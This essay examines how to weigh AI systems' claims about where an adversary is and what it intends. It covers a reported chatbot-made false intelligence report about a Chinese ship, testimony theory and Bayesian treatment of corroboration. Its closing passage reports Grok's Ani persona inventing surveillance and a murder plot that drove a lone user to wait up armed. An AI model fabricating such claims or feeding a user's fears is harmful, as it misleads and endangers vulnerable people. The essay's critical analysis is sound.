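# When an AI says it knows where an adversary is and what it intends: whether to believe it and how to check

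## What is being claimed when an AI says it knows where an adversary is and what it plans?

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and private people now get statements from AI systems about where an enemy is and what it intends to do. The US Defense Department has more than 300 AI projects in development. Congressional auditors surveyed ten of them in 2026, and the tasks included identifying battlefield targets and processing surveillance, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A private person may instead ask a commercial chatbot such as Grok about a threat.

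The listener is whoever receives the AI's statement and has to decide what to believe or do. The adversary is a person, group, state or machine whose aims conflict with the listener's and who may hide or mislead. Statements about an adversary's location or plans are hard to handle because the listener usually cannot check them directly, or cannot do so in time.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated within the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report was false, and its central finding came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September 2026, and nearly everything known about it comes from their reporting.

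The incident began when a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on a ship's cargo manifest, the list of what it has on board. US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, had produced the reporting. The chatbot combined publicly available material with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, from government holdings, and wrongly identified what the ship was carrying. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* follows CNN's account closely here.

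The analyst then used AI again to put the answer into the standard form of an intelligence report, and sent it out. The format matters because military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable, as the Israeli news site Ynet notes. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as looking like any other.

Preparations to intercept the ship were well advanced. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints some of CNN's text, in which four sources described plans to intercept. Two of them said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of those two and another source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials only then went back to the report, discovered how the analyst had made it, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.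 They called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The AFP news agency's summary in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), notes that CNN also did not specify where the ship was bound. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* lists two more unknowns that bear on who was at fault: what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding, and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error.

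The wide coverage also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Outlets from Romania to Singapore carried the story, but they all drew on the same CNN article and so on the same few anonymous people. Corroboration is independent only when the second source's errors don't share a cause with the first's, so these retellings add none. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* reports that the Defense Department said it does not comment on specific intelligence reports, which neither confirms nor denies the story. Three senior Democratic senators asked for inspector general inquiries, but their letter relies on public reporting, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that nothing they released independently establishes the incident. The outline of the story is probably right, given four sources and no denial, but details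 that rest on one person deserve less trust.

### The parts of a claim

The statement "This ship is carrying nuclear weapons components" combines claims about who the adversary is, where it is, when it was there, what it is doing, and what it intends by doing it. Any of these can be wrong while the rest are right. The first three make up a location claim, a statement that a named adversary is or was at a given place at a given time. The last is an intention claim, a statement about what an adversary plans, wants or will do.

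Most of the claims about the ship seem to have been true. Nobody in CNN's account disputes that the vessel was Chinese or that it was in the Middle East. The claim about its cargo was false, which undermined any conclusion about the purpose of the voyage. The true claims can still mislead, because an officer who confirms the ship's location may trust the rest of the report more without having learned anything about the cargo.

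A contact's position can be accurate enough to shoot at while its identification is wrong. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other, as Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* recounts. The crew made this error, not an AI. They knew where the contact was but mistook a friendly jet for an anti-ship cruise missile of the sort that Houthi forces had been firing for months. The investigation quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* found that the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

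Location is often the easiest part to establish, at least for something large. Chinese firms tracked the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford on its way to the Middle East and marketed such findings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026). But a location means little without a time. US assessments from May 2026, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), indicated that Iran could use mobile launchers inside its damaged missile sites to move missiles elsewhere, and that it still had about 70% of its launchers. A report that missiles are at a site may therefore be correct in the morning and out of date by the evening.

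Knowing where a ship is also doesn't show what it is doing. Trevithick (2026), in *Chinese Cargo Ships Clandestinely Gather Signals Intelligence*, covers a report that Chinese merchant ships collect intelligence while doing their ordinary business. If the report is right, a freighter on a normal route might be trading, spying or both, and its track would look the same in each case.

An adversary's intention is the hardest part of the claim to check. *US Intelligence Indicates China Is Preparing Weapons Shipment to Iran* (Bertrand, Britzky and Cohen, 2026) reported intelligence in April 2026 that China was preparing to send Iran shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. China's embassy in Washington denied it. Even if no missiles ever arrived, the claim could have been true in April, because governments drop plans, sometimes because the plans have become public. If missiles did arrive, that would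 support the claim, though China might have made the decision weeks after the report. Someone who could get to the place could at least settle a claim about location by looking.

### Why the listener cannot simply look

The difficulty is getting there to check. To see what was in the Chinese ship's hold, the US military would have had to put an armed party on board, which might itself have set off a conflict with China.

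Checking by observation can also be slow, even for the side with the most reason to look and the best equipment. After the United States and Israel struck Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that a conclusive damage assessment would take time because the sites were deep underground and hard to access. An early US assessment that leaked to the press was made with only low confidence.

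Secrecy also makes these claims harder to check, for insiders as well as outsiders. The intercepts in the ship case were classified, so no member of the public could have examined them. Months later, CNN's reporters still could not find out what the cargo was, even with several sources inside the system. A private person who hears from a chatbot that somebody means them harm has no intercepts to check.

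Adversaries also know that others are looking, and they can hide what they have. Before the June 2025 strikes, outside experts suspected that Iran had already hidden the core components of its nuclear program. Fortune (2025) mentions satellite images of bulldozers and trucks, but a picture of a truck doesn't show what it is carrying. Drones are even harder to find, since Iran can build them in small warehouses that are easy to conceal, as a US official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If a search finds nothing, there may have been nothing there, or the adversary may have hidden it well, and a listener who already believes the claim can always choose the second explanation.

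The ship report could still be checked. Officials did so successfully by looking into where its conclusion had come from, rather than by inspecting the ship, and nobody had to leave an American vessel to do it.

### What kind of machine is making the claim

"AI" covers at least three quite different kinds of system here, and they go wrong in different ways.

An image classifier labels what is in a picture or searches a large collection of pictures for things that resemble a sample. Poulson's *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* describes a demonstration of one such tool, called RAIC. The presenter used an image generator to make a picture of a chalk map of the United States as seen from above, gave it to the tool as a template, and got back hundreds of matches from aerial photographs of Milwaukee, including real chalk maps. This is impressive, but a match shows only that something in a photograph looks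 like the sample. It does not establish whether the thing is what it looks like, whether it is still there, or what anyone intends to do with it.

A data-fusion platform combines records from many sources, such as satellite images, ship transponders, intercepts and old databases, into one picture of who is where. Its particular weakness is that it can match the wrong records or treat an old entry as current, as reportedly happened with outdated geographical data in the US strike on Minab in Iran. The display can look just as clear when it contains these errors.

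A chatbot takes almost any question and answers in ordinary prose. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Developers train the model further to give useful answers, and often connect it to search tools and databases. The US military's platform, GenAI.mil, offers research, document formatting and analysis of video and imagery, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. More than 1.3 million personnel had used it within five months, according to Pentagon figures reported by TechRadar. Desmarais (2026), in *AI on the battlefield*, discusses media reports that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot Claude in operations against leaders in Venezuela and Iran.

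These systems overlap in practice. The chatbot in the ship case merged public and secret material, as a fusion platform does, and delivered the result as prose. A classifier's match comes with an image that a person can look at, but a paragraph about a ship's cargo may come with no evidence unless the analyst insists on seeing the documents it is based on.

One useful question for any of the three is whether the system had any data from which it could have learned this fact at that time. In the ship case it had the reporting on the manifest and the intercepts, but it is much less clear whether that was the right kind of data. A manifest lists what the shipper declares, and a smuggler of weapons parts has good reason to declare something else.

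Fabrication is when a system produces a specific, plausible statement that no evidence available to it supports. Most people call it hallucination, which Ynet explains as information that sounds credible but is false. The two definitions don't match exactly, because a fabricated statement can be true by luck and a false one can come from misreading real evidence. Press accounts mostly treat the ship report as a hallucination, and The Maritime Executive writes that the chatbot made its conclusion up. CNN, as quoted by Slashdot, says more narrowly that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material". That could describe an invention, but the chatbot could equally well have mistaken a real item on the manifest for something more sinister. A reader can catch an invention by asking for the supporting document and finding that there isn't one, whereas catching a misreading may take somebody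 who knows what the item is.

### The source and the claim

Source reliability is how often a source has been right on claims of the same kind. Credibility is how likely one particular claim is to be true, given its source, its content and everything else the listener knows. People often confuse the two, and the standard report form in the ship case made this easy to do. Commanders had good experience with reports that looked like this one, but human analysts had written those reports from evidence, so that experience was little help in judging how well a chatbot could identify cargo.

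The words "of the same kind" matter in that definition because a system with an excellent record on the positions of ships may have a poor record on their contents, or none at all. Building a record also requires someone to go back and check which claims came true. Without that follow-up, source reliability is a guess, and follow-up is far from assured. In the auditors' survey, three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, KJZZ reports.

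Credibility also depends on a claim's content, including its base rate, which is how often such claims are true or such events happen, judged before considering the present evidence. In April 2026 the US Navy seized the Touska, an Iranian-flagged ship that was reportedly carrying chemicals from China for making ballistic missiles, according to Pulse Nigeria's *US says seized Iranian ship was carrying Chinese chemicals* (2026). An officer who remembered the seizure might well have found the report about the Chinese ship believable. But the Touska was already under US sanctions, and missile chemicals are a far more ordinary cargo than parts for a nuclear weapon, which must be rare. The seizure therefore raises the odds that some ship from China is carrying military cargo for Iran, but gives much less support to the claim that this one was carrying nuclear components.

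A source may also attach a probability to what it reports. The listener then needs to know the source's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match the share of such statements that prove true. If a well-calibrated system marks a hundred statements as 80% likely, about eighty of them turn out to be right. A system that is right only half the time is still perfectly calibrated if it gives each answer a 50% probability. The public accounts of the ship report mention no probability, and readers had to infer its certainty from the layout and tone. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that the spread of AI through military systems may create false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' view of a crisis.

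## Can an AI's word alone give a listener knowledge?

The officers who received the report about the Chinese ship had no evidence of what was in the hold except the report itself. People learn most of what they know from what others tell them, including history, science and their own date of birth. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony (Gelfert, *Testimony*, 2018).

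On the usual account, a belief counts as knowledge only if it is true, the believer has good enough grounds for it, and it isn't true merely by luck. The report was false, so it gave the officers no knowledge of the cargo. They may still have had good grounds for believing it, depending on how much a listener has to find out about a source before trusting it.

### Evidence first or trust first

Philosophers in Hume's tradition think the listener needs evidence before believing testimony. They are called reductionists because they hold that trust in testimony reduces to ordinary perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they require the listener to have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not rest on more testimony. The listener must also have no unanswered "defeater",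 meaning evidence that the testimony is false or probably false. The best argument for requiring positive reasons is that a weaker condition would permit gullibility. Someone could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger on a random website just because nothing counted against the post.

Reductionists disagree about what a listener's reasons for believing a speaker have to show. Global reductionists want evidence that people's reports are reliable in general, while local reductionists want evidence about this speaker on this occasion. Elizabeth Fricker objects to the global version on the grounds that testimony is not all of one kind. For example, your friends are very reliable about which music they like and less so about politics. The objection also applies to AI systems, whose track records differ from one kind of claim to another, so the local version fits an AI. That version is demanding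 because a manufacturer's assurance that the system works is itself testimony, and somebody has to have checked whether it is true.

Non-reductionists, such as Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid and, more recently, C. A. J. Coady, hold that a listener may believe what people say unless there is a reason for doubt. Coady argues that nobody could meet the global reductionist's demand. To confirm that Alice usually tells the truth, I might ask Bob, and to confirm that Bob does, I might ask Carly, and eventually I either come back to Alice or need yet another person. Nor does anyone have time to check enough medicine or history personally. If the demand were right, people would hardly ever be justified in believing each other, which is very hard to accept. Local reductionism avoids that regress but has trouble with the case of a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to the hotel.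 The traveller seems entitled to believe the answer while knowing next to nothing about the stranger.

I think this argument is strong for people but weak for AI. Reid defended default trust because he thought God or nature has disposed humans to tell the truth, believe what they hear, and sense when a speaker is untrustworthy. Developers train a language model to produce likely text and then useful text. The ability to sense when a person is untrustworthy is also little help with a program that writes every sentence in the same even tone. And the stranger in the street has probably walked past the hotel, which a language model has not done.

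Some non-reductionists rely less on human nature. Tyler Burge holds that a person may accept anything intelligible that is presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to, and this appears to cover a chatbot's answer. But the presumption is easily lost, as an example in Goldman's *Experts* (2001) shows. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and color of each passing car. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A chatbot with no current data about an adversary is in the same position as that speaker, and anyone who knows that chatbots make things up has a reason for doubt before asking anything.

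Both schools, then, would advise an informed listener not to take the AI's word alone. A follower of Burge might excuse a listener who has never heard that chatbots make things up, but a reductionist would not. Either school could defend the officers in the ship case until somebody found out how the analyst had made the report, because they apparently took it for ordinary intelligence and had long experience of such reports. That defence isn't open to the analyst, who knew from the start that the answer came from a chatbot.

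### Whether an AI testifies at all

Both schools assume that there is a speaker. On Coady's definition, a speaker testifies by offering a statement as evidence for a claim, and the statement must in fact be evidence for it. The speaker must also have the competence or credentials to state the matter truly, and must address people who need evidence on an unsettled question. A chatbot's paragraph about a ship's cargo reaches people who need evidence, but it is doubtful that the chatbot is competent and more doubtful that it intends to offer evidence. On Jennifer Lackey's broader definition, a statement can count as testimony if the listener reasonably takes it to convey information, whatever the speaker intended, so an AI might testify in that sense.

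Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's output gives no reason for belief unless a human vouches for it. They follow Robert Brandom in treating assertion as an act for which others can hold the speaker responsible. People can demand reasons from a speaker, blame them for carelessness, and stop listening next time. Nobody can meaningfully do this to a machine, they say, so it cannot assert and therefore cannot testify. The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* emphasizes reputation, which people ought to stake on what they publicly assert. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) also denies that the language models of its time could assert, because they could not transmit knowledge as successful assertions do. It treats this as separate from the dispute between Hume's followers and Reid's over what listeners need to be justified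 in believing a speaker.

Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" at red things. The parrot doesn't understand what follows from something's being red, but a person who hears the squawk can infer that something red is in front of it, just as one can infer from a photocell's signal that light is falling on it, because the two reliably go together. Sparrow and Flenady think AI output is like the squawk. I think this comparison weakens their conclusion. If someone has established that the squawks go with red things, then a squawk is evidence of red, and it doesn't become better evidence when a human takes responsibility for it. They can reply that anyone who hasn't checked the parrot's reliability is relying on someone who has. That is true of nearly every real listener, and it may be the more useful part of their argument.

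A case of Lackey's also counts against the view that testimony gives knowledge only because the speaker takes responsibility for it. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, who knows as much about your friend as you do, overhears. Your friend has assured you but not Evelyn, yet her belief looks just as well founded as yours. Vouching probably helps indirectly, because people who will have to answer for a mistake tend to check first. But vouching doesn't guarantee adequate checking. In the ship case, the analyst put the chatbot's answer into the standard form and so vouched for it in the eyes of everyone who read it, but whatever checking the analyst did failed to catch the error.

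Sparrow and Flenady argue that someone can vouch for a machine without understanding its inner workings. It can be enough that a person with a record of sound judgment has watched the machine over time and found it reliable. But they consider "the machine said so" an excuse that does not justify the claim. In war, they argue, if an AI only lists targets but people routinely attack whatever is on the list, its involvement is no less troubling than if it had decided to kill.

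Other philosophers look for a middle position. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) classifies the listener's belief, rather than the machine, by whether the person takes the output at face value, as they would a speaker's word, or treats it as an instrument reading. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, accepts that present AIs probably lack the intentions that testimony requires, but proposes reasoning about them as if they were human testifiers when they resemble them closely enough. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model is built from the products of people's testimony but lacks the standing of someone who testifies, though a person or institution that adopts its output can supply the missing review and correction.

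*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which is mainly about AIs' reports of their own inner states, goes further towards treating AIs as speakers. It points out that people already adjust their trust in an AI by subject and track record, and argues that this is how people treat a witness. But people do the same with a cheap thermometer, so the habit is weak evidence that they are treating the AI as a witness.

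### Instruments and speakers in practice

The classification matters because it changes what the listener should ask for. With an instrument, the listener should ask for a measured error rate. A radar operator wants to know how often the set shows a contact where there is none and how often it misses a real one, in weather like today's. The operator doesn't have to consider motives, because a radar has none. With a human informant, the listener asks about competence and sincerity, meaning whether this person could have found out and whether they are being honest. An informant who has never told anyone anything before has no error rate, but the listener can ask how the informant came to know and follow up the answer.

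An image classifier fits the first pattern well because its job is narrow, and somebody can run it on ten thousand labelled pictures and count the mistakes. A chatbot fits much less well because it will answer almost any question, so it has no single error rate. The listener needs the error rate for questions of this kind, asked in this way, with these data connected, and often nobody has measured it.

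Asking a chatbot how it knows is also less useful than asking a person. It can invent a plausible account of its sources as easily as a plausible claim about a cargo, so the listener has to open the documents. Sincerity also still matters. Even if a chatbot has no intentions, it may show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, and somebody may have arranged for its output to mislead. The cautious course is to make both sets of checks, since a listener can ask for a chatbot's error rate and its documents without first deciding what a chatbot really is.

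### Choosing between experts when the facts are secret

Suppose that one AI system places an enemy unit in a town and another places it in the hills. Goldman raised a similar problem about human experts, asking how a novice, who has no trustworthy opinion on the subject, can reasonably believe one expert over another. Bell notes that Rico Hauswald has already posed the two-AI version. Secrecy puts nearly everyone in the novice's position, since even a naval officer who knows a great deal about ships may have no idea what a particular ship is carrying.

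Goldman thinks the problem can sometimes be solved. He starts with the example of a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. He lists five kinds of evidence for judging experts.

A novice usually can't judge the premises of an expert's argument, since they belong to the expert's field. Goldman suggests that if one expert in a debate answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. He admits that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, because skilled debaters give them too. With a chatbot they are no guide at all, because it will argue fluently that the adversary is in the town or in the hills, whichever the user asks for. The listener can still use the part of the argument that they can check. An analyst with the right clearance can open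 the intercept that the chatbot cites and see whether it mentions the hills, but a private person usually has no comparable source to open.

People give too much weight to the number of sources that agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and points out that a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Agreement can be uninformative even when the followers are not perfectly obedient. Suppose a second chatbot would repeat the first one's answer 80% of the time, whether the answer was true or false. Its agreement would leave the odds that the answer is true unchanged, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is 1. If it would repeat a true answer 80% of the time but a false one only 20% of the time, its agreement would make the odds four times better. Chatbots that learned from much the same text, or that read the same faulty database, may be closer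 to the first case. Agreement is useful when the second source reached its view in a different way, for example from a different sensor, and the listener has to check that it did.

Appraisals by other experts include degrees, licences and work experience for people, and test scores and official approval for an AI. A medical degree is evidence of skills that nobody examined, because human abilities tend to come together. An AI system's abilities come together less predictably, so a high score on general intelligence tests is weak evidence that it can read cargo manifests well. An appraisal is useful if the evaluators tested the system on claims of the same kind and already knew the answers. Secrecy can also make such testing difficult, because outside evaluators may not have access to the relevant material.

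Another kind of evidence is a source's interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Novices can often find out who is paying even when they can't assess the science, and the same is true when the facts are secret. The listener can ask who built the system, who profits if it finds threats, and whether the question was a leading one. For example, "What weapons parts is this ship carrying?" can prompt a different answer from "What is this ship carrying?" Secrecy limits this kind of evidence less than the others, but it can mostly only lower trust, because a system with no discernible bias may still lack accurate information about where the enemy is.

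Goldman thinks an expert's **past track record** may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check some of that record without expertise, because facts that are out of reach at one time can be obvious later. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Claims about an adversary sometimes become checkable in the same way, as when a ship arrives in the port that the AI named. Many never do, as with the Chinese ship's cargo, and those that do may be the easy ones. An armed force can log the AI's claims and wait to see which prove true. A private person who asks a chatbot about one threat, once, is more like Goldman's juror, who has no opportunity to look up the witnesses' records.

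### The lucky guess

A commander asks a chatbot which of five valleys hides an enemy missile launcher. The chatbot has no images, intercepts or reports about the launcher. It names the third valley because that valley appears most often in old news stories, and the launcher happens to be there. The commander now has a true belief but does not know where the launcher is, because the chatbot would still have named the third valley if the crew had parked in the fourth.

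A pair of cases from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that the commander's decision to trust a chatbot without data is only part of the problem. Wilma has known Fred for years as a reliable man, and he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In the good case, Fred knows this. In the bad case, Fred is making it up, which is out of character for him, and Barney happens to be at the conference. Wilma has the same evidence and is equally careful in both cases, yet she seems to know where Barney is only in the good case.

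An AI system can be in Fred's place. Suppose a system has correctly located nineteen of the last twenty launchers from satellite images. The next time, the image feed fails, and the system guesses a likely valley and happens to be right. The commander has a true belief and excellent grounds for it but still lacks knowledge, and the display may look the same as it did the other twenty times.

The chatbot's guess has no causal connection to the launcher. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asks when chatbots' statements about their own minds count as evidence, and takes two conditions from the philosophy of testimony, reference and causation. Roughly, the words have to be about the thing in question, and the thing has to have played a part in producing them. The chatbot's answer about the launcher meets only the first condition. By contrast, when a camera photographs the launcher and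 a classifier labels the picture, the launcher's position is one of the causes of the answer.

An AI may be able to give a listener knowledge that it doesn't have. Lackey describes a teacher, Stella, who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately from sound textbooks. Her pupils plausibly learn it from her. Some philosophers disagree because they think speakers can pass on only what they themselves know. If Lackey is right, a chatbot that accurately summarizes a good intercept could give an analyst knowledge even if it has no beliefs.

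Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, are much more sceptical. They argue that a language model's output matches the facts only when its learned probabilities happen to coincide with them or when some outside mechanism constrains it. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because it makes every correct unaided answer a coincidence. A model reliably names Paris as the capital of France because much of its training text says so, and the text says so because it is true. But no training text records where a launcher moved last night, so a model without a live source could get its location right only by coincidence.

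A correct answer is less likely to be luck when there are more possible answers, and Goldman uses this to argue that novices can recognize real expertise. A blind guess among five valleys is right one time in five, but a blind guess among the 1,600 ten-kilometer squares in a region 400 kilometers on a side is almost never right. But adversaries don't choose their locations at random. A warship may spend much of the year in its home port, so a system that always names the port will often be right without any information about where the ship is now. It will be wrong whenever the ship has sailed, which is when the commander most needs to know where it is.

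## How much should the claim, and the details that seem to confirm it, change a listener's mind?

A commander who can't know which valley hides the launcher can still estimate the chance that it is in the third one, and can ask how far the AI's answer should move that estimate. Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, tells the commander how to do this. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1 in 100 is the same as odds of 1 to 99, because the claim is true in one case for every 99 in which it is false. The rule is:

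odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

### One alarm, then another

Suppose one ship in 100 on a route carries weapons, and an AI system examines every ship. It raises the alarm for 90% of the ships that carry weapons and for 5% of those that don't, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 90 divided by 5, or 18. An alarm therefore raises the odds that a ship carries weapons from 1:99 to 18:99, which is a probability of 18 in 117, or about 15%.

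Out of 10,000 ships, 100 carry weapons, and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 ships that carry none, which makes 495 false alarms. So only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%, though many people expect something closer to 90%. An alarm is still useful, because a flagged ship is about fifteen times as likely to carry weapons as one picked at random.

The result depends heavily on how likely weapons were before the alarm. The same alarm would raise the probability to 67% if one ship in ten carried weapons, but only to about 0.2% if one in 10,000 did. Shipments of nuclear weapon parts must be closer to the second case, so the claim about the Chinese ship would still have been very probably false even if it came from a chatbot with this fairly good record. The absence of an alarm is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10 divided by 95, and it lowers the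 chance of weapons from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940.

Suppose a second system with the same error rates also raises the alarm about this ship, so the officer sees two alarms on the screen. If the second system's errors are independent of the first's, the odds rise by another factor of 18, to 324 to 99, and the probability reaches about 77%. If the second system simply copied the first alarm, it would have agreed whether or not there were weapons on board, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 15%.

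The officer usually won't be sure whether there was any copying. If there is an even chance of it, the two alarms together justify a probability of about 25%. Even a one-in-ten chance of copying lowers the probability to about 53%, from 77% with no copying, because copying produces two false alarms much more often than two separate mistakes do.

### What makes reports independent

In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann work out when reports that fit together should make a listener more confident. In their example of a murder inquiry, one witness says that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit between these reports adds little support if the witnesses agreed on a story beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred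 the knife and the affair from it. Bovens and Hartmann call a source independent, even if it can make mistakes, when it learns what it reports only by observing that very fact and is not influenced by the other reports or the facts behind them.

AI systems easily break both conditions. A chatbot with a search tool can find another system's report and repeat it, so the two reports are not independent. A chatbot can also infer what a ship is carrying and why from a single observation, such as the ship leaving a certain port at night with its transponder off. The resulting paragraph seems to contain three findings, but two of them are inferences from the first.

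Agreement between two systems is also weaker evidence when they share data, even if neither has seen the other's work. In the example of the two alarms, most of the false ones could come from errors in one cargo database that both systems read. If the database misleads both systems on 4% of ships without weapons, and each system makes a mistake of its own on about 1%, each still has a false alarm rate of 5%, so testing either system alone would not reveal the shared errors. But when both raise the alarm, the probability of weapons would be about 17% instead of 77%.

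Shared models are harder to spot than shared data. Counting vendors won't reveal them, because two products from different companies may run on the same language model. Both products may then misread the same phrase on a manifest in the same way.

Circular reporting happens when a claim comes back to the people who first made it and looks like confirmation. Suppose an analyst files a chatbot's answer about a ship's cargo in a database. A week later a colleague asks a different chatbot about the ship, and it retrieves the analyst's entry and restates it. The colleague files that too. The database now holds two reports, but neither rests on an observation of the cargo. The remedy, which is tedious, is to trace every report back to what a person or sensor observed and count the observations. Shared mistakes can help, because if two reports misspell a ship's name in the same odd way, one probably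 comes from the other.

When reports are independent, their agreement can be strong evidence even if each source is poor. The philosopher C. I. Lewis made this point in 1946 about unreliable witnesses who separately tell the same story, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* recounts. A false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories, so two false witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one.

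Agreement between two systems can make a location claim much more likely to be true. Suppose a launcher is equally likely to be in any of 1,600 squares on a map. Two systems look for it, and each names the right square one time in ten and a random wrong square the rest of the time. If one system names a square, there is a 10% chance that the launcher is there. If both name the same square, the chance is about 95%. On a map of only 100 squares, it would be about 55%, because two wrong answers would coincide more often. Each square on the larger map is less likely to begin with, but more likely once both systems name it. In a chapter on testimony, Bovens and Hartmann call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

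All of this assumes that wrong answers are scattered across the map, but they often cluster. Two systems with no current data may both guess the enemy's best-known base, regardless of where the launcher is.

Vague reports also gain less from agreeing than precise ones do. Bovens and Hartmann illustrate this with tests for a faulty gene, but it also applies to finding a launcher on the map of 100 squares. If both systems have the 90% and 5% rates from the ship example and name the same square, the probability that the launcher is there is 77%, as before. If instead each names a block of ten squares, and the blocks share only one square, the probability for that square is lower. Before the reports, there was a 1% chance that the launcher was in the shared square, an 18% chance that it was in only one of the blocks, and an 81% chance that it was in neither. For each system that must be wrong,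 the weight of a possibility is divided by 18 (90% divided by 5%), which leaves weights of 1, 1 and 0.25. The probability for the shared square is therefore 1 out of 2.25, or about 44%. A commander who looks only at where the circles on a display cross will overestimate the chance that the launcher is there.

Lewis thought that agreement could add credibility only if each source already had some. The philosopher Laurence BonJour disagreed, arguing in 1985 that enough agreement among independent witnesses would show that they were telling the truth, even if nobody had any reason to believe one of them alone. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right, given the standard definition of independence. Under that definition, if we already know whether the claim is true, learning of one report doesn't change the probability of another. This lets us multiply the reports' likelihood ratios, and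 a worthless report has a ratio of 1, so any number of them leaves the odds unchanged.

Not everyone thinks this settles the matter. Michael Huemer published an early version of the argument in 1997 but later decided it was mistaken, partly because he now preferred a different definition of independence. He also adopted a different definition of a worthless report and showed that BonJour's view is consistent with the new definitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that the proof does not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. This has some intuitive force. If two strangers both mention that the getaway car had one broken headlight, it is hard to see how they could agree on that unless both saw the car.

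Incidental details can be good evidence when two separate witnesses give the same ones. A chatbot can produce as many details as anyone likes, but they all come from one source, so they don't show that separate witnesses agree.

### The plot against Adam Hourican

Adam Hourican, a former civil servant from Northern Ireland, is a father in his fifties who lives alone. He downloaded Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, out of curiosity. Soon after his cat died in early August 2025, he was spending four or five hours a day talking to Ani, a character in the app. He recorded many of the conversations and later gave the recordings to the BBC, whose article MyJoyOnline republished.

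Within days Ani told Hourican that it could feel, and that xAI was watching them both. It claimed to have got into the company's meeting logs and found a meeting about him, and it listed the attendees, from well-known executives to junior staff. Hourican searched for the names and found they belonged to real people. Ani also named a real company in Northern Ireland that it said xAI was paying to follow him. He took this as evidence that the story was true.

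He also experienced things that didn't come from the chatbot. A large drone hovered over his house for two weeks, and he filmed it. Ani said it belonged to the surveillance company. Then his phone's passcode stopped working.

One night that month Ani told Hourican that people were coming to kill him and would make it look like suicide. SAN's *Grok told him he was in danger. He got ready for ‘war’* quotes recordings that include a timetable: at about three in the morning the killers would message him from Ani's number, lock his phone before he could reply, and fake his location to show that he had gone for a walk. Hourican waited at his kitchen table with a knife and a hammer. At three he took the hammer outside and found nobody there.

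Ani also told him that the drone's call sign was "red fang", that it flew at 3,000 feet, and that its last signal had come from 300 yards west of his house. SAN reports that Ani said this after he found the street empty, while Futurism places it before he picked up the hammer. Depending on the order, these details may have helped send him outside or helped keep the story going afterwards, but they are equally unsupported either way.

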